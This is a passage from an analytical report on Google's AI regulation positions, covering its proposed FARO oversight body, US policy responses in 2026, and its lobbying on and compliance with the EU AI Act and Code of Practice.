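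Walker had a better reply to the worry that common standards would push every developer towards the same methods. He said FARO should regulate "outputs, not inputs", setting goals and letting engineers decide how to meet them. But the procedural audits fit badly with this principle because, as long as they were the only audits, they would examine a company's process rather than what its models do.

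The effect on smaller companies is harder to judge. The initial threshold would exempt almost all of them, because few can afford that much computing. But Walker told Frazier that smaller models were becoming more capable, which is why he prefers to test capabilities. Under a capability test, a small company with a dangerous model would have to join and pay for audits designed around Google and its largest rivals. That might be right on safety grounds, but how the fees are divided would then matter, and Google has not proposed a formula.

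FARO also raises a constitutional problem, because Congress may let a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency stays in charge. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduced a paper by Frazier on the same problem for AI. FARO would be more vulnerable to such a challenge if it had more power to stop a release on its own.

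### Everyday AI and copyright

For AI less advanced than frontier models, Google would mostly keep existing law. It argues that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it, and that chatbots raise consumer and social problems that differ from the security problems of frontier models. Rules on fraud, privacy and employment already exist, and courts and agencies know how to apply them. Google now limits its 2023 hub-and-spoke idea to these everyday uses.

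Google asks for some new federal rules. Chatbots used by children would have to remind them that they are not talking to a person, filter out sexual and romantic content, and avoid encouraging emotional dependency. Platforms could not use game-like rewards to keep children engaged, and chatbots would have to pause a conversation about suicide and show where to find help. Google would also require AI services to mark generated content with watermarks or tamper-resistant records of its origin. Google already has its own watermarking system, SynthID.

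Google wants far less change to copyright law. It considers training on public web pages to be fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and compares a model to an art student walking through a gallery. Website owners could opt out with a machine-readable tag. If a model produced a copy of a protected work, the work's owner could ask for the copy's removal. Google opposes automatic filters that would judge whether something is "too similar" to an earlier work, and prefers voluntary deals in which it pays for material that is not public.

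The gallery comparison leaves out the commercial side of the dispute. An art student rarely competes with every artist in the gallery at once, but a chatbot can use a newspaper's reporting to answer a question, leaving the reader no reason to visit the paper. Gondwe adds that an opt-out works for a publisher with lawyers and engineers, but a freelance journalist may never learn that a company has used her work. Both have the same formal choice, but because the company collects by default, she has to find out and object.

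Gondwe's larger complaint is about the division between frontier and everyday AI. He argues that by putting cyberattacks and biological weapons in one category and everything else in another, Google influences which harms lawmakers treat as urgent. He says existing law usually requires a particular act, an injured person and a responsible institution, but AI can do damage when not all three are present, as when a manager's software ranks applicants, assigns shifts and recommends dismissals through many small decisions. His other example is a local newsroom that loses readers to search summaries although nobody has clearly copied an article. Google has an interest in that case because it runs the dominant search engine.

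The split is still a defensible way to assign work. A body of weapons and security specialists would judge hiring software poorly, and the proposal doesn't stop Congress from strengthening employment or competition law. But Gondwe is right that Google proposes much less for these slower harms than for children's chatbots, and that "existing law" is a weak answer where it provides no remedy.

### Hassabis's version and the response in Washington

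In mid-July, about three weeks after the white paper, Hassabis published his own proposal for a body modelled on FINRA. It attracted far more attention than Walker's. As Kahn describes it, AI companies would again fund the body, but the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

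This plan was stronger than Google's in two respects. The new body would test the models themselves from the start, whereas the white paper begins with audits of paperwork. The plan also included a path from voluntary testing to testing as a condition of sale. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, still wanted a precise roadmap for that change and independent audits. Google has not said which version it prefers where the two differ.

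Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation, thought it had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, said the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. According to Kahn, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise the regulator. Google had not included the commission among its three suggested overseers. By July 23, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* treated agreement between the industry and the administration as a real possibility.

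The administration chose a weaker measure, a voluntary accord that Pichai and other technology executives signed at the White House on September 29. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and create a board committee to study the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Google got something close to the procedural audits in its white paper, but without a FARO to receive the reports.

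Some senators wanted much more. *Senate's Proposed AI Kill Switch Could Give Washington Veto Power* (Ehsan, 2026) described a September draft that could let federal regulators block a frontier model before release. Senator Maria Cantwell also had a framework by October. By early December, neither had become law and no FARO existed. Trump still opposed legislation, and Congress was at an impasse.

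On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the main ones: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. The rules would also let the government block training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb costs that would put makers of small custom models out of business.

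Google does not appear to have answered Amodei's plan directly. Hassabis had backed the general direction of Amodei's first appeal in September. On the day of the second appeal, Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". He did not say whether Google would accept a government power to block its models, and Walker's white paper does not propose one.

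## Google's positions on European AI law

The European Union has a binding AI law of a kind that Congress has not passed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it took effect in stages from 2024. It lets officials order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. Google spent years asking for a narrower law, mainly arguing that developers of general-purpose models should not have legal duties of their own. The final law imposed those duties, and Google then signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting them.

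### Two sets of duties

The Commission designed the Act as a product safety law, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring (rewarding or punishing people for their general behaviour). Uses in areas such as hiring, education and credit are "high-risk". Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the data, document how the system works and assess it before it goes on the market. Chatbot developers mostly have to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, and spam filter developers have almost no duties.

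This scheme had no obvious place for a model like Gemini, which can write a poem or rank job applicants. Legislators therefore added separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into many products. These developers must document the model, tell businesses that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it for severe dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

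### What Google asked for

In May 2020, before there was a draft law, Google sent the European Commission a 45-page response to its AI white paper. The response said that many existing laws already applied to AI and that new rules should fill specific gaps, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones* (2020). Google also wanted a narrower definition of AI, arguing that the Commission's "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope" (quoted by Rappler). Google's summary of the response, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, recommended that existing regulatory reviews cover AI and that companies assess any remaining high-risk uses themselves.

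The dispute over general-purpose models began in 2022, when France, then chairing the council of national governments, proposed duties for their developers. Google told the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to developers, according to *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023). In a paper that July, Google called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk". It argued, as it later did in Washington, that developers often don't know how a system will be used, while deployers do. Google's Marian Croak had made a similar case in April at a Politico event that Google sponsored. Two of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act took part in the event.

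By October 2023 ChatGPT had made it hard to exempt developers altogether, and Google adjusted its request. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) accepted closer scrutiny of the most capable models, but proposed doing this through a code of practice that the Commission would draw up with industry and AI experts. Binding rules would apply only to general-purpose systems in high-risk applications. Google rejected thresholds based on computing power because two models trained with the same amount of it can differ greatly in safety if only one developer has tested carefully. It recommended performance tests instead, and compared them to crash tests for cars.

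The comparison with cars is a good argument against computing thresholds. But it doesn't support Google's opposition, in the same paper, to compulsory outside testing before and after release, because a new type of car needs a public authority's approval before it goes on sale in Europe. Google had practical reasons to object: there were no agreed standards for such tests, there were too few qualified testers, and a tester who worked for several rivals might learn all their secrets.

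Critics replied that a deployer may know how a model is used but cannot fix it, because only the developer knows how it trained the model and can change it (summarised in Perrigo, 2023, *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*). In April 2023, more than 50 institutions and experts signed an open letter against exempting general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute (2023) and the Mozilla Foundation also foresaw that a developer could easily escape the law by banning high-risk uses in its terms, which would leave any customer who broke those terms with all the responsibility.

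### A bank that uses Gemini

If a bank builds a tool on Gemini to score personal loan applicants, the Act treats this use as high-risk. Schyns warned that such a tool might repeat past discrimination, the same danger that had led Google's reviewers to refuse a lending system. The table compares who would carry each duty.

| Duty | Google's proposals, 2022–23 | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the loan tool's risks, check its data and document it | The bank | The bank, because it built the tool |
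| Have trained staff oversee the tool, and tell applicants about it | The bank | The bank, because it uses the tool |
| Tell the bank what Gemini can and cannot do | Google, if a voluntary code asked for it | Google |
| Publish a summary of Gemini's training material | Nobody, at least for copyrighted works | Google |
| Test Gemini for severe dangers | Google, under a voluntary code | Google, if the model poses systemic risk |

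Google's October 2023 wording would have allowed regulation of general-purpose systems "serving as components" in high-risk applications, but Google did not explain which duties, if any, it would then carry itself. This left some doubt about the first column of duties, which Croak's 2022 position would have left with the bank.

The bank does most of the work of finding and correcting unfair scores either way, which is reasonable because only the bank can compare the tool's scores with what happened to its loans. The Act mainly adds a duty on Google to give the bank information. If the bank finds that the tool marks down applicants from immigrant neighbourhoods, it can remove their postcodes, rewrite its instructions to Gemini or stop using the tool. It cannot retrain Gemini, and the Act doesn't clearly oblige Google to do so. The Act's duties on systemic risk cover large-scale dangers, which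 would rarely include one bank's unfair lending. The critics therefore won legal duties on developers, but not a general duty to repair a model whenever a deployer finds a fault.

The disclaimer that Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute feared also survives in a limited form. If the bank repurposed a finished Google product, such as the Gemini app, Google would have to help it comply unless Google had clearly specified that the app must not be turned into a high-risk system. Google would still have its duties for the underlying model.

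### The lobbying record

Many of these papers are public because Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, obtained them through freedom of information requests. Schyns, writing for the group, counted 28 meetings on AI between Google and members of the European Parliament by mid-January 2023. The lobbyist with the next most meetings was the consumer organisation BEUC, with 18. In 2023 Google had ten meetings on AI with European commissioners or their staff, while all civil society groups together had twelve, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The parliamentary count is incomplete because most members did not have to report their meetings, and meetings are better evidence of access than of influence.

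According to the papers, Google in 2023 called a duty to disclose copyrighted training material "unnecessary and difficult to implement". It also wanted the duty to disclose AI use to apply only to deepfakes, which would have let many text chatbots operate without being identified as AI. Google did not answer Perrigo's questions about its lobbying before *Time* published the article.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in November 2023 that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements for general-purpose models out of the law. That was premature, because the deal negotiators reached the next month included several. Google did get some of what it wanted. The Act doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, provides for a code of practice, and doesn't require outside testing of every model. But developers have binding duties, including on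 copyright, however their models are used, and a new AI Office within the Commission supervises them. The Act also relies mainly on the computing threshold that Google had opposed. Google has since accepted such a threshold as a temporary starting point for FARO.

### Signing the Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the code adds no legal obligations but gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories document each model on a standard form, respect machine-readable opt-outs when they collect web pages for training, and give copyright owners a way to complain. For models with systemic risk, they also write a safety framework, much as Google had promised in Seoul, and send the AI Office a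 report on each model. They must also bring in outside evaluators for these models unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

Early in 2025, Google cast doubt on whether it would sign the AI Code of Practice, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. CEOInterviews, a site that compiles executives' public remarks, quotes Walker as saying that a draft had "taken something of a wrong turn" by requiring heavy bureaucratic review of all general-purpose models. In April, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported campaigners' allegation that companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the text.

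On July 30 Walker announced in Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the company would join. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google signed without opting out of any measure. Walker wrote that the final version came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals", and hoped that it would give Europeans access to good AI tools as they became available. He did not mention a more practical reason for signing, which was that Google's legal duties would begin three days later in any case, and without the code it would have had to convince the Commission that some other method was adequate.

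Walker still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. He did not say which provisions he meant. EU law already lets companies mine published text unless the owner has opted out, and Google's American proposal includes a machine-readable opt-out, so any disagreement over copyright must be about how far the code goes beyond that. The word "approvals" is misleading, because neither the Act nor the code requires the Commission to approve a model before release, though preparing the safety report could delay a launch. The worry about trade secrets has more basis, because Google must give regulators and business customers technical details it would not otherwise share, although regulators must keep them confidential.

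Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Kroet (2025) reported that it was then the only American technology giant to have refused. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google shared some of xAI's objections but accepted the copyright chapter anyway. All three companies remain bound by the Act, so Meta has to show compliance by other means, as does xAI for transparency and copyright.

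### The case for simpler rules

After signing, Walker turned to the overall amount of EU regulation. At a Politico summit in Brussels in autumn 2025, he pointed to more than 100 new EU regulations affecting the digital economy since 2019 and repeated his request for rules on AI's outputs. He also cited an estimate that up to 83% of Chinese companies use generative AI, compared with about 14% in Europe. The two figures came from different estimates, and Google elsewhere used the European one for AI in general, so the true gap could be much larger or smaller.

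He continued the argument in Dublin on February 9, 2026, at the Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA), a think tank that organised the event with Google. Ireland was due to take over the presidency of the EU's council of governments in July. The IIEA's announcement, *A Fireside Chat with Kent Walker*, listed topics including how Ireland could use the presidency to push for measures to "unleash Europe's digital competitiveness". The Currency reported that Walker told the audience the newer EU technology laws "have lots of open questions" about their interpretation, and that Ireland should take simplification further. Part of this complaint is hard to dispute, because a company cannot easily prepare for duties that regulators have not yet explained. But clearer guidance would also address it, without reducing the duties.

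According to Fakti.bg, Walker told the Financial Times the same month that the EU faced a paradox because it wanted growth but restricted the technology needed to achieve it. He called for "open digital sovereignty", in which Europe would control key technologies while using the best foreign products, and American companies would work through European partners. This would suit Google, which already sells cloud services through Thales in France and Schwarz Group in Germany.

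Walker supports the case for simpler rules with large economic forecasts, and Google paid for or helped produce the main ones. In *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe* (Walker, 2023), he said that Google had commissioned the Public First consultancy's report, which forecast a €1.2 trillion gain to the EU economy from generative AI. In Brussels he used the same figure for widespread AI adoption and added €450 billion from faster innovation, an estimate from a report Google produced with Implement Consulting Group. In his post on the code, he gave a forecast of 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year by 2034, without naming its source. Implement has done other such work with Google, including *Enabling an AI-first and future ready Irish economy* (2026).

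Walker disclosed in 2023 that Google funded the forecasts, and the funding does not make them wrong. But they support his case for changing the law less than they appear to, because the headline figures estimate what Europe could gain if businesses adopted AI widely, not how much of that gain the AI Act prevents.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed some simplification in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The next day Debbie Weinstein, who runs Google's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, called it "a step in the right direction". She also asked for "enough time and clarity for more businesses to prepare", according to BetaNews' *Google calls on European governments to update tech regulations to embrace AI*.

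The part on AI came into force on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, so the bank in the example gained 16 months. Duties for AI in products, such as toys, that other safety laws cover moved to August 2, 2028. The law also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material.

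The delay matches Weinstein's request for time, but it mostly helps companies that build or use high-risk systems. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which apply to Gemini however customers use it. The German internet industry association eco had complained about this omission. Google had also warned in 2023 against dividing supervision between the AI Office and at least 27 national authorities. The Omnibus negotiators took up part of that problem, namely the AI Office's role when one company makes both a model and the system built on it, as Google does with the Gemini app. They had still not settled it in April 2026, according to a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026).

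In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) said they had traced "Big Tech's fingerprints" on the proposals. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, invited Google to respond to their analysis and recorded no reply. The proposals do resemble Google's requests, but others wanted the same thing. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had called for a one-year delay, as heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reported. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were late. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that postponement would itself create legal uncertainty. It also opposed a proposal to stop registering systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk, because the public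 would have no way to check those judgments.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, the maximum would be roughly $12 billion. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model at the centre of the dispute over Google's Seoul promise, but not to Gemini 3.

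As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no action against Google under these powers. The public record of Google's compliance is thin. It includes *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, a web page where regulators and businesses that build on Google's models can ask about the models' documentation, as the code requires. The page is evidence that Google has set up a process for these requests, but not of how fully Google answers them. Google has a separate channel for copyright complaints.

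Google has faced more immediate pressure from EU competition law. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission adopted measures on sharing Google's search data with rivals, after pressing the company to open Gemini services to competitors. Walker objected that the new rules could backfire.
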